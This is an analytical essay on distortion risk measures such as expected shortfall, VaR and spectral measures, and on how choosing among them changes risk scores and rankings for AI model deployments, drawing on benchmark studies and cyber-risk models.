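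For that last step, Wang and Ziegel, Kusuoka and Tasche all assume a probability space without atoms, which contains an event of every probability between 0 and 1. The theorem can fail on a short list of scenarios. Suppose there are only two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the score is 0.9 times the harm in the less likely state plus 0.1 times the harm in the more likely one. This rule is monotone, additive and shifts correctly. It is also law-invariant, but only because no two different harms on this list have the same distribution. Writing it as a distortion measure would require h(1/3) = 0.9 and h(2/3) = 0.1, but a distortion function cannot decrease. An evaluator who works from a few scenarios can avoid this problem by imposing the requirements on every bounded distribution of harm, including those that the list cannot produce.

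### What each requirement excludes

Without law invariance, the other conditions still lead to a Choquet integral, but the capacity need not depend on probability alone. Bettels and Weber treat distortion measures as the special case in which it does. The wider class allows for doubts about the probabilities. In Ellsberg's paradox, people prefer to bet on an urn with a known half-and-half mix of colours rather than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No ordinary probability for the unknown urn explains both preferences, but a capacity can, as Schmeidler argues in his later paper *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). An evaluator might similarly want to give more weight to a 1% chance of catastrophe that a panel guessed than to a 1% chance estimated from thousands of trials, but law invariance rules this out.

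This seems to me the costliest of the four conditions for dangerous-capability scores, where many of the probabilities will be guesses.

Santos and colleagues give a practical argument for having the score depend only on the distribution. Anyone who estimates risk from data sees only draws from the distribution, so the data alone would not be enough to estimate a score that also depended on something else.

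Without monotonicity, h can decrease over part of its range, which allows scores such as the mean plus twice the Gini deviation. Like the mean plus two standard deviations, this score can rate a gamble as worse than a certain loss equal to the gamble's largest possible loss.

The constant-shift property mainly fixes the score's unit. A constant does not vary, so it is comonotonic with every harm, and Santos and colleagues note that comonotonic additivity already implies ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + cρ(1). Dropping the property therefore admits only multiples of distortion measures, such as twice the mean, and the useless rule that scores everything zero. The unit matters if a regulator wants to compare the score with a limit in dollars.

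Dropping comonotonic additivity allows many more risk measures, such as the entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)], which satisfies the other three conditions. With θ = 0.05 per million dollars, a 1% chance of losing $100 million scores 18.1, and a 1% chance of losing $200 million scores 108. This would suit a regulator who thinks the larger loss is more than twice as bad as the smaller one. But if the regulator scores deployments separately and adds the results, a developer could split the $200 million risk equally across two identical deployments that always fail together. The reported total would drop from 108 to 36.2 with no change in the harm, whereas under a distortion measure the total would stay the same.

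Wang and Ziegel defend the condition in similar terms for banks, arguing that merging two risks that don't hedge each other should leave the required capital unchanged. They also show that the condition is close to what Yaari assumed. Yaari's axiom about averaging prospects, applied to comonotonic harms and combined with the rule that a harm certain to equal c scores c, is equivalent to comonotonic additivity plus the constant-shift property. This leaves open whether the condition suits harms that make one another worse.

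### Subadditivity and mixtures of expected shortfall

The four conditions leave h free to be any distortion function, including the jump that defines VaR. Subadditivity, the requirement that a total never scores more than the sum of its parts, narrows the choice to concave functions. Tasche's proof rests on an identity for two failure events:

1_A + 1_B = 1_(A or B) + 1_(A and B)

Both sides count how many of the failures occur. The event "A and B" lies inside "A or B", so the right-hand side is comonotonic and scores h(P(A or B)) + h(P(A and B)). Subadditivity requires this to be at most h(P(A)) + h(P(B)). If A and B each have probability p, and the chance that both occur is p − d, the chance that at least one occurs is p + d, and therefore

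h(p + d) + h(p − d) ≤ 2h(p)

Since this must hold for every p and d, and h never decreases, h is concave. Conversely, every concave h gives a subadditive measure.

VaR fails the test. Suppose two independent deployments each have a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss. VaR at 0.95 is zero for each. The chance that at least one loss occurs is 7.84%, so VaR at 0.95 for the total is $100 million. A regulator who approved each deployment on its own VaR would miss the combined risk. VaR can also fail when losses have continuous distributions. Tasche gives an example of two such losses, independent of each other and each with a VaR of 98 at level 0.99, whose total has a VaR of about 203.

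In finance, a measure is coherent if it is monotone, subadditive and positively homogeneous and has the constant-shift property. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed this definition in 1999. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every harm by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Here, it follows from monotonicity and comonotonic additivity. Of the eight rules compared earlier, only VaR is not coherent.

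Kusuoka proved that every coherent measure that is also law-invariant and comonotonically additive is a weighted average of expected shortfalls:

ρ(X) = ∫ ES_τ(X) m(dτ)

The weights m are nonnegative, sum to 1 and are spread over levels τ from 0, where ES is the mean, to 1, where it is the worst case. Kusuoka, who credits Delbaen with suggesting the result, included a continuity condition that Tasche later showed to be unnecessary. The distortion function of ES rises in a straight line and then stays flat at 1. The result holds because any concave distortion function is a weighted average of functions with this shape, and averaging distortion functions averages their scores with the same weights.

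For a smooth h, the weight on ES for the worst share s of outcomes has density −s × h″(s), and the mean gets a further weight of h′(1). With h(s) = √s, half of the weight is on the mean. Only 5% is on levels above 0.99, but X has an ES of 100 at all of those levels, so they contribute 5.0 of X's score of 10.2, while the mean contributes 0.5. Kusuoka also proved that the weights are unique, so this breakdown does not depend on the derivation.

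Without comonotonic additivity, a coherent, law-invariant score is the largest from a set of such mixtures, by Kusuoka's more general theorem. A regulator might create such a rule by asking two expert panels for a distortion function each and always using the higher score. Suppose one panel chooses the proportional hazard transform with r = 1/2 and the other the dual power transform with k = 10. X then scores 10.22, from the first transform, and Y scores 18.91, from the second. Their comonotonic total scores 29.03, slightly less than the 29.13 that additivity would require. Kusuoka's theorems assume a space without atoms; *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) examines the representation on spaces that have them.

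Subadditivity makes the sum of the separate scores an upper limit on the score of the total, whatever the dependence between the deployments. Comonotonic harms reach this limit because the measure is comonotonic additive. With h(s) = √s, no joint pattern of X and Y can give a total score above 24.6. An evaluator who knows each deployment's distribution but not how their failures coincide can therefore still report an upper limit, though it may be well above the actual score. Tasche notes that VaR has no such easy limit, and that finding the worst joint pattern for it is hard.

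### The case from robotics

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make the closest existing argument for using these conditions to judge the safety of machines. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires an owner to deposit money before putting a robot to work. The deposit must satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs the robot may cause, and the size of the deposit is the robot's risk. This interpretation requires costs to be measured in money, which they assume from the start.

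Majumdar and Pavone then propose six axioms: the four conditions above, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. In terms of deposits, a known extra cost of $1,000 adds $1,000 to the deposit, two robots that always do badly together need the sum of their separate deposits, and no pair of robots needs more than that sum. Positive homogeneity is redundant, as before, but stating it makes the link with coherence clear. The agency could just as well be certifying deployments of an AI model, but the argument for subadditivity would differ. Majumdar and Pavone justify it partly by saying that one robot can make up for another's failure, whereas harm from one AI deployment does not usually undo harm from another. The combined harm can still score less than the sum of the separate scores, because the two deployments' worst years need not coincide.

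To show what goes wrong without the axioms, Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers under four equally likely disturbances. Controller 1 has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and controller 2 has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so controller 1 is never worse and is sometimes better. Robotics researchers often measure risk as the mean plus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 1, controller 1 scores 3.75 and controller 2 scores 3.4375. A robot using this measure would choose controller 2, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom this measure satisfies, but it also satisfies the constant-shift property, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

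Their example against VaR has three outcomes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One option costs 1, 2 or 3 and the other costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion. VaR at level 0.7 is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so it ranks the second as less risky despite the 20% chance of a ruinous cost. Subadditivity is the only one of the six axioms that VaR violates. The example doesn't add any costs together, so subadditivity applies to it only indirectly, by making h concave. With a concave h, the score for a harm is never below its mean, and the mean of the ruinous option is about 2 billion.

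Majumdar and Pavone call the measures that satisfy all six axioms "distortion risk metrics", which excludes VaR. Bernard and colleagues use "distortion risk measure" for a measure built from any distortion function, and note that those with concave functions are usually called "spectral". Distortion measures therefore reward diversification under Majumdar and Pavone's definition, but not in general. Majumdar and Pavone also work with a finite set of outcomes, where the two-state rule described earlier satisfies all six axioms but is not a mixture of expected shortfalls, so their representation theorem needs the richer space that Kusuoka assumed.

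They themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotonic additivity. A humanoid robot's cost might combine a penalty for leaning with a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one of these tasks without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate risk scores would mean, and they ask whether such cases need different axioms. A regulator can usually approve or refuse two AI deployments separately, which makes the sum easier to interpret. The same difficulty arises within a single deployment if one attack both costs money and injures people, because nobody can authorise one harm without the other.

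Risk scores can also be inconsistent over time when decisions are made in stages. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan's ES is too high today but will be acceptable at the next stage whatever happens. They recommend removing the inconsistency by applying a distortion measure one stage at a time, starting from the last. They concede that the result is harder to interpret than a score computed from the total.

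## Choosing the distortion function

Subadditivity still allows any concave h, and choosing one means deciding how much weight to give a rare catastrophe. If a deployment causes harm c with a small probability p and otherwise causes none, its score is h(p) × c, while its expected harm is p × c. The measure therefore multiplies the expected harm by h(p)/p, which approaches the slope of h at zero as p shrinks.

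### The weight on rare outcomes

The table gives the factor for the measures defined earlier.

| Measure | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ES at 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| ES at 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dual power, k = 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 18 | 87 |
| Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

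The distortion functions for ES and the dual power transform have a finite slope at zero, so the factor by which they multiply a probability levels off as the probability falls. Once it has levelled off, these measures trade probability against size at the same rate as the mean. For example, ES at 0.99 gives a score of $1 million both to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million and to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so its factor keeps growing as the probability falls, and it gives the same two risks scores of $0.32 million and $1 million. The distortion function for VaR is flat near zero, so VaR ignores any harm whose probability is below 1 − τ.

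A convex h gives the tail less weight than the mean does, as *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* points out. With h(s) = s², for example, a 1% chance counts as 0.01%. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) equates risk aversion in Yaari's theory with h(s) ≥ s. Concavity is a stronger condition, which also ensures that the score never falls when outcomes become more extreme but expected harm stays the same.

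The value h(p) is the certain loss that is as bad as a probability p of losing 1, so a regulator can choose it by judging which certain loss is as bad as the risk. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $100. The dual power transform in the table equates this risk with a certain loss of about $1,000, the Wang transform with $8,700, ES at 0.99 with $10,000 and the square root with $100,000. Evaluation results cannot show which of these is right, because they are evidence about S, and two regulators who agree on S at every level of harm can still disagree about h. Surveys could show which trade-offs people make, but whether a regulator ought to adopt them is a question about values.

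### A ranking reversal

Suppose model A causes a loss of $10 million with probability 0.05 and model B causes a loss of $100 million with probability 0.004. Neither causes any other harm.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| ES at 0.95 | 10 | 8 | A |
| ES at 0.99 | 10 | 40 | B |
| VaR at 0.99 | 10 | 0 | A |
| Dual power, k = 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 | A |
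| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 2.6 | 4.9 | B |
| Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | 2.2 | 6.3 | B |
| Worst case | 10 | 100 | B |

Switching from ES at 0.95 to ES at 0.99 reverses the ranking, and switching from ES to VaR at 0.99 reverses it again. Only 0.4% of model B's outcomes are harmful, so all of its harm lies beyond the 99% quantile.

B's loss is ten times A's, so B scores worse exactly when h(0.05) is less than ten times h(0.004). Under the mean, h(0.05) is 12.5 times h(0.004), so A scores worse. B scores worse under ES at levels above 0.96, under proportional hazard for r below about 0.91, under the Wang transform for λ above about 0.25, and under dual power for k of 11 or more. These thresholds don't correspond to anything in the world, so a regulator who picked k = 10 because it is a round number would settle the ranking by accident.

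The ranking can also depend on harms unrelated to either model. *Additive consistency* proves that the mean is the only distortion measure whose rankings never change when the same independent risk is added to both options. Suppose the public already faces an independent deployment with the same distribution of harm as A. Under ES at 0.95, adding A gives a total score of 10.5 and adding B gives 17.2, even though A scores worse alone. A regulator who wants to limit total harm should therefore compare the totals with each model included, even when they know each model's own score exactly.

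### When the choice does not matter

When one model's harm first-order dominates another's, every h gives the same ranking, apart from ties. When the survival functions cross, as they do for A and B, a weaker ordering may still apply. Y is above X in the increasing convex order if, for every threshold t, the expected harm in excess of t is at least as large under Y:

E[max(Y − t, 0)] ≥ E[max(X − t, 0)] for every t

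*Systemic Risk* (2019) notes that every distortion measure with a concave h respects this order. This is because the order holds exactly when Y's expected shortfall (ES) is at least as high as X's at every level, and every concave distortion measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels. Conversely, if every concave measure ranks Y at least as bad as X, then ES does so at every level, and the order holds.

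Deployments X and Z from the earlier tables have equal means, but X has more of its expected harm above any threshold between $0 and $100 million, so no measure with a concave distortion function h scored Z above X. VaR can score Z higher because its h is not concave. At level 0.85, VaR is 0 for X and 1 for Z.

A model can be worse than another under every concave h only if its mean and worst case are both at least as high, because ES equals the mean at level 0 and the worst case at level 1. These two conditions are also sufficient when the survival functions cross only once. B has a higher worst case than A but a lower mean, so concave measures can disagree about which is worse. If B's probability of a loss were 0.005 instead of 0.004, the means would be equal and every concave measure would rank B at least as bad as A. A better estimate of that probability would therefore do more to settle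 the comparison than arguing about h.

### Dominance tests on language models

Researchers have used dominance to compare language models, though not on dangerous capabilities. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) treats larger scores as better, so bad outcomes lie in the lower tail. Its second-order dominance is the increasing convex order with the sign reversed. One model dominates another if its average score over the worst share p of its outputs is at least as high as the other's for every p.

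Real score distributions seldom satisfy this at every p, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far a pair falls short. For first-order dominance, they square the gap between the two quantile functions at each level. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap that comes from levels where the model being tested for dominance does worse. It is 0 if that model dominates and 1 if the other one does. For second-order dominance, they use running totals of the quantiles instead. To rank several models without setting a threshold, they average each model's ratios against all the others and put the lowest average first. They test whether the differences are significant by repeatedly resampling the data.

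One of their experiments compared the toxicity of five open models. They took about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 non-toxic ones, sampled ten completions per prompt from each model, and scored the completions on six measures such as insult and threat. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic, with the smaller Llama 2 models in between. First- and second-order dominance tests ranked the models the same way on the combined prompts. Falcon 40B moved from fourth place to second when they scored the prompt together with the completion, so the choice of text to score affected the ranking in this experiment more than the choice between first- and second-order dominance.

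Another experiment compared 12 models on eight measures of how well they followed instructions. Ranking by mean win rate, the usual method, placed Flan-T5 sixth, while the dominance rankings placed it at or near the bottom. A win rate counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses, and Flan-T5 had the heaviest tail of poor outputs.

Strict second-order dominance would remove the need to choose among concave functions h. The relative tests don't, because they rank models even where no dominance exists. Suppose model A's harm quantile is 10 higher than model B's over 4.6% of levels, and B's is 90 higher than A's over 0.4% of levels. After squaring, B accounts for 88% of the gap, so the first-order ratio ranks B as riskier. The second-order ratio instead compares running totals of harm, counted from the worst outcome. These are higher for A at most levels, and A accounts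 for 85% of the squared gap between them, so this ratio ranks A as riskier. Squaring and averaging the gaps is therefore another way of choosing weights, and it is less visible than stating h.

Nitsure and colleagues mainly combined their metrics with a formula that ignores dependence between them. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by comparing all the metrics jointly. One model dominates another if their outputs can be paired so that the first does at least as well on every metric in every pair. On nine metrics and 12 models, a relaxed version of this test agreed more closely with ChatGPT's ranking of the models than did the methods that first merged the metrics into one score.

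*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies stochastic dominance during training. The original Safe RLHF method trains a model to be helpful while limiting the average cost of its responses, where cost is a harmfulness score given by a second model. The paper replaces this limit with a requirement that the cost quantiles improve on those of a reference model, and lets the developer choose which quantiles to weight most heavily. One set of weights corresponds to expected shortfall (ES).

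Their results contain a ranking reversal like the one between A and B. Across three training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the ES-weighted version had a higher mean cost than the Safe RLHF version but a lower average cost in the tail. It also gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for the Safe RLHF version. So whether the new training made the model safer depends on the weights, which Chittepu and colleagues say developers should choose to suit the deployment.

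### Scores in use

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied ES at 0.95 to social harm in *SHARP*. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three language models judge each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined the four ratings into one harm score per response, on a logarithmic scale, and averaged each model's scores on its worst 5% of prompts.

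Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ES, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, 8.40. Their means were 0.16 and 2.15. The mean and ES order only one of the 55 pairs of models differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.463 against 0.449, but a lower ES, 3.50 against 3.78. The ranking also remained highly stable when Abhishek and colleagues moved the tail level to 0.90 or 0.975. They could statistically separate 80% of pairs, and most of the rest were close neighbours in the ranking, as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are.

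The choice between the mean and ES therefore hardly affected the ranking of these models. The abstract of *SHARP* reports more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but no two models differ this way in the overall scores. The tail analysis does add a breakdown by type of harm. Bias accounted for 44% of the tail score of Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable claims were the largest contributor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%.

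SHARP's main score is a distortion measure, apart from a small difference in how it treats ties at the quantile. However, it summarises a distribution over prompts rather than the distribution of total harm over possible futures. Abhishek and colleagues describe the weights inside their harm ratings as expressions of stakeholders' risk preferences, which others may reasonably set differently. The choice of 0.95 as the quantile level also expresses such a preference.

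*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that comes closer to dangerous capabilities. The dashboard covers four risks named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It is a research project, not an official EU tool. It scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, using a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. Each model is tested on several altered versions of an item, including one set in a realistic multi-turn deployment.

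Users can switch between an average and a "worst-case" score. The average is an ordinary mean, which is a distortion risk measure once the scale is reversed so that larger values are worse. The worst-case option takes the lowest score for each item across its versions, then averages those scores over all items. It lowers every model's score, by 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72.4, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50.

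This second option is not a distortion measure of the pooled results. Suppose a model is tested on two versions of each of two items and fails two of the four tests. If it fails one version of each item, its worst-case score is 0. If it fails both versions of one item, its worst-case score is 50. The pooled results are identical but the scores differ, so the rule breaks law invariance. The rule makes sense for representing an attacker who rephrases a request until something works, but it still counts every item equally, so it adds no weight to rare or severe harms.

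The drop also depends on how many versions the evaluators try. If a model failed each of five versions independently with probability 0.1, its average score would be 90 and its worst-case score would be 59. Applying the dual power transform with k = 5 to each item gives the same worst-case score. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, because a human checker judged that 17% of a sample of altered items no longer tested the original harm.

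A slider on the dashboard combines the safety score s with a general capability score c, using the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. For any w above 0, the combined score lacks the constant-shift property, so it is not a distortion risk measure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose comparing models by the probability that a response exceeds a severity threshold, and test this on runaway and repetitive outputs. That probability is one point on a survival function, not a distortion measure. When two models' survival functions cross, their ranking depends on the threshold, much as a VaR ranking depends on the level. The estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

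### One function or a range

A regulator who sets a limit needs one h. Model B passes and model A fails under ES at 0.95 with a limit of $9 million, but the results reverse under ES at 0.99 with a limit of $20 million. A developer allowed to choose h after seeing the results could get either model approved. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds a similar weakness in public rankings of AI agents, where the rule for valuing results can change which system ranks higher. Fixing h in advance also keeps scores comparable from year to year.

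One reason to report a range is that a single score doesn't show how much the verdict depends on h. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the mean, VaR, ES or another weighting of quantiles, along with a threshold, when selecting instructions for a chatbot. Its method for quantile-based scores puts an upper bound on the whole quantile function, which gives a bound on any such score, so adding more functions to a report need not require more tests.

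If h can be any concave function, B's score can be anything from 0.4 to 100, so the choice of h needs to be restricted further. A regulator could require only that h never multiply a small probability by more than K. The lowest possible score is then the mean, and the highest is ES at level 1 − 1/K. With K = 100, scores range from 0.5 to 10 for A and from 0.4 to 40 for B.

Two models' ranges can overlap even when their ranking is not in doubt, because the same h has to apply to both. If B's probability of a loss were 0.005, its range would be 0.5 to 50 and would still overlap A's, but no concave h would rank B as safer. A graph of ES at every level avoids this problem. It shows where the two models' curves cross, at 0.96 in the original example, and anyone can use it to compute any concave distortion score.

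It is probably better to base the decision on a single h, fixed before testing, and also publish the full ES curve. Readers may need help interpreting the curve. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their dashboard, 17 agreed that they could tell which aggregation option was on, but only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

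## The harm scale and the total across deployments

Fixing h in advance settles how to weight probabilities, but an evaluator still has to supply the probabilities and assign an amount of harm to each. Deriving either from a cyber range result takes several more steps.

### From a test result to an amount of harm

To get from a test result to harm, an evaluator has to estimate how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, how many attackers will use it, how often they will try, how often they will succeed, and how much damage each success will cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates these quantities for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each of its risk models, the expected annual loss is the product of the number of attackers,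 the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A new AI model then raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to 6 and the success rate to 2%. The expected loss becomes 30 × 6 × 0.02 × 10 = $36 million a year, which is 3.6 times as large even though none of the inputs more than doubled.

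Published data are mainly useful for describing the situation before AI. Murray and colleagues took their baseline figures from security companies, government agencies, police reports and past cases, and had an expert check each model. The data are sparse because attackers seldom describe their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Figures for how often a given kind of attacker gets past a given kind of defence are especially rare.

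The estimates of how AI changes each factor come from expert judgement. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated what value a factor would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI model could solve. Each expert made about 50 estimates, then revised them after discussion with the others. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, yet the risk models show the largest increase from current AI in phishing, which depends on social engineering.

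The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total loss were higher than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as high.

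In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss was lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the skewed baseline ranges, which lowered the mean. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their "state of the art" dates from October 2025, more than a year before the Zero Energy results.

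### Uncertainty about the mean

A tail score also needs a distribution of how losses vary from one year to the next, which these models do not provide. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that each run of the simulation draws one value per factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values together. The resulting distribution shows only how unsure the experts are about the expected loss.

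In the ransomware example, if every expert were certain of the four factors, every simulation run would give $36 million, and expected shortfall (ES) at 0.95 would also be $36 million. But the number of successful attacks would still vary. If each of the 180 attempts succeeds independently with probability 0.02, the worst 5% of years have 7.9 successes on average, and ES at 0.95 is about $79 million, so applying a distortion measure directly to the simulation's output would miss more than half of the ES.

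The remedy is to draw the factors first and then use them to simulate a year's attacks. The methodology paper lists this as a possible extension and warns that the current version probably underestimates risk when rare losses are very large. It recommends modelling tail risks separately.

The factors can also be correlated. The methodology paper notes that its models do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one in which 45 groups each succeed 3% of the time and one in which 15 groups each succeed 1% of the time. The averages are still 30 groups and 2%, but the expected loss is $45 million instead of $36 million.

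Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find a larger gap in a simulation of AI agents that handle customer accounts. Both are US Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, and they chose their numbers for illustration. An attack in the simulation makes harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach at the same time. Multiplying the averages of the factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation is $1,775.

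Turning a scenario model into the harm variable X of one deployment requires further assumptions. The cyber models cover every attacker in a scenario and assume they all have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. A single deployment has safeguards and serves only some of the attackers, and some of those it blocks will switch to another model. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether X includes all the harm done through the deployment or only the increase in harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without it. The increase seems better for deciding whether to release the model, and the full amount seems better for judging how much harm the public faces. In the ransomware example, the expected increase is $36 million − $10 million = $26 million. For distortion measures other than the expected value, subtracting the baseline score from the new score is guaranteed to give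 the score of the increase only if the increase and the baseline harm are comonotonic.

Estimates of harm outside cybersecurity have less to draw on. The methodology paper describes how Luca Righetti starts from a hypothetical result, such as AI enabling another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become. Biological attacks have been rare in recent years, which limits how high the baseline risk without AI can be. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline, because it can't happen without AI.

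### Risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into categories of expected harm and fixing the safeguards for each category in advance. Where numbers are available, it would define a tier as an X% chance of Y harm, measured in lives, dollars or another unit. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

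A limit on the probability of exceeding a given loss is a limit on value at risk (VaR). "At most a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million" means S(100) ≤ 0.01, which holds exactly when VaR at 0.99 is no more than $100 million. Like VaR, the limit doesn't depend on how large the losses above $100 million are. Adding a second limit, such as at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 billion, still leaves the size of losses above $1 billion unconstrained.

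Tiers based on expected harm can also order systems differently from tiers based on the chance of exceeding a given level of harm. In the earlier ranking example, model A has the higher expected harm, but only model B has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a loss above $50 million. A regulator who adopts tiers is therefore still choosing one or more distortion functions.

AI companies have mostly not published limits precise enough to use in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a condition an outsider could measure.

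Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits numerical tiers because it has incident records and established methods. They doubt that anyone can yet estimate the severity of loss of control, and they regard damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative. For such harms they suggest describing representative scenarios, with the top tier for a scenario that occurs in full and lower tiers for partial versions. These tiers are ordered, but the distances between them have no definite size.

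### How the scale changes a ranking

Most distortion measures depend on the distances between harm values. Suppose one deployment causes harm 1,000 with probability 0.01 and another causes harm 50 with probability 0.05. An evaluator could use these harm values directly or convert them to the logarithmic scale log₁₀(1 + x), which is common for quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

| Measure and scale | Harm 1,000, probability 0.01 | Harm 50, probability 0.05 |
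|---|---|---|
| ES at 0.95, original scale | 200 | 50 |
| ES at 0.95, logarithmic scale | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| VaR at 0.96, original scale | 0 | 50 |
| VaR at 0.96, logarithmic scale | 0 | 1.71 |
| VaR at 0.995, original scale | 1,000 | 50 |
| VaR at 0.995, logarithmic scale | 3.00 | 1.71 |

ES reverses its ranking when the scale changes. A harm of 1,000 is 20 times as bad as a harm of 50 on the original scale but less than twice as bad on the logarithmic scale, which is too little to make up for its lower probability.

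VaR ranks the two deployments differently at different levels, but at each level the ranking is the same on both scales. Under any continuous increasing change of scale u, the 99% quantile of u(X) is u applied to the 99% quantile of X, so the larger of two quantiles stays larger.

Changing the harm scale can never reverse a ranking only if the distortion function h takes no values other than 0 and 1, which gives VaR, the right quantile or an extreme such as the worst case. Suppose instead that h(s) = a for some probability s, with a strictly between 0 and 1. A harm c with probability s then scores ac, which is more than the score of a certain harm slightly smaller than ac. On a strictly concave scale u with u(0) = 0, the uncertain harm scores a × u(c) and the certain one scores almost u(ac), which is larger because u is concave, so the ranking reverses. With h(s) = √s, for example, a 1% chance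 of harm 1,000 scores 100 and a certain harm of 90 scores 90, but on the logarithmic scale log₁₀(1 + harm) they score 0.30 and 1.96.

Switching from dollars to euros multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change any ranking. On a logarithmic scale of the form log₁₀(1 + x), a change of units can change the ranking. If the harms in the table are in dollars, restating them in thousands of dollars makes them 1 and 0.05. The logarithmic ES scores are then 0.060 and 0.021, so the first deployment is worse again.

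Any increasing change of scale preserves first-order dominance but can break the weaker increasing convex order. When harm is measured in dollars, no concave h rates deployment Z as worse than deployment X. On the scale log₁₀(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars, the mean rates Z as worse, at 0.27 against 0.05 for X.

A small reversal of this sort appears in published results for language models. Abhishek and colleagues combined their ratings of each response into a harm score between 0 and 1, then converted it to a logarithmic scale that stretches out the scores near 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher ES at 0.95 than Qwen3 235B on the original scale (0.971 against 0.967) but a lower one on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895). The models are close enough that sampling error could explain either order, but both scales were applied to the same responses, so the change of scale alone accounts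 for the reversal.

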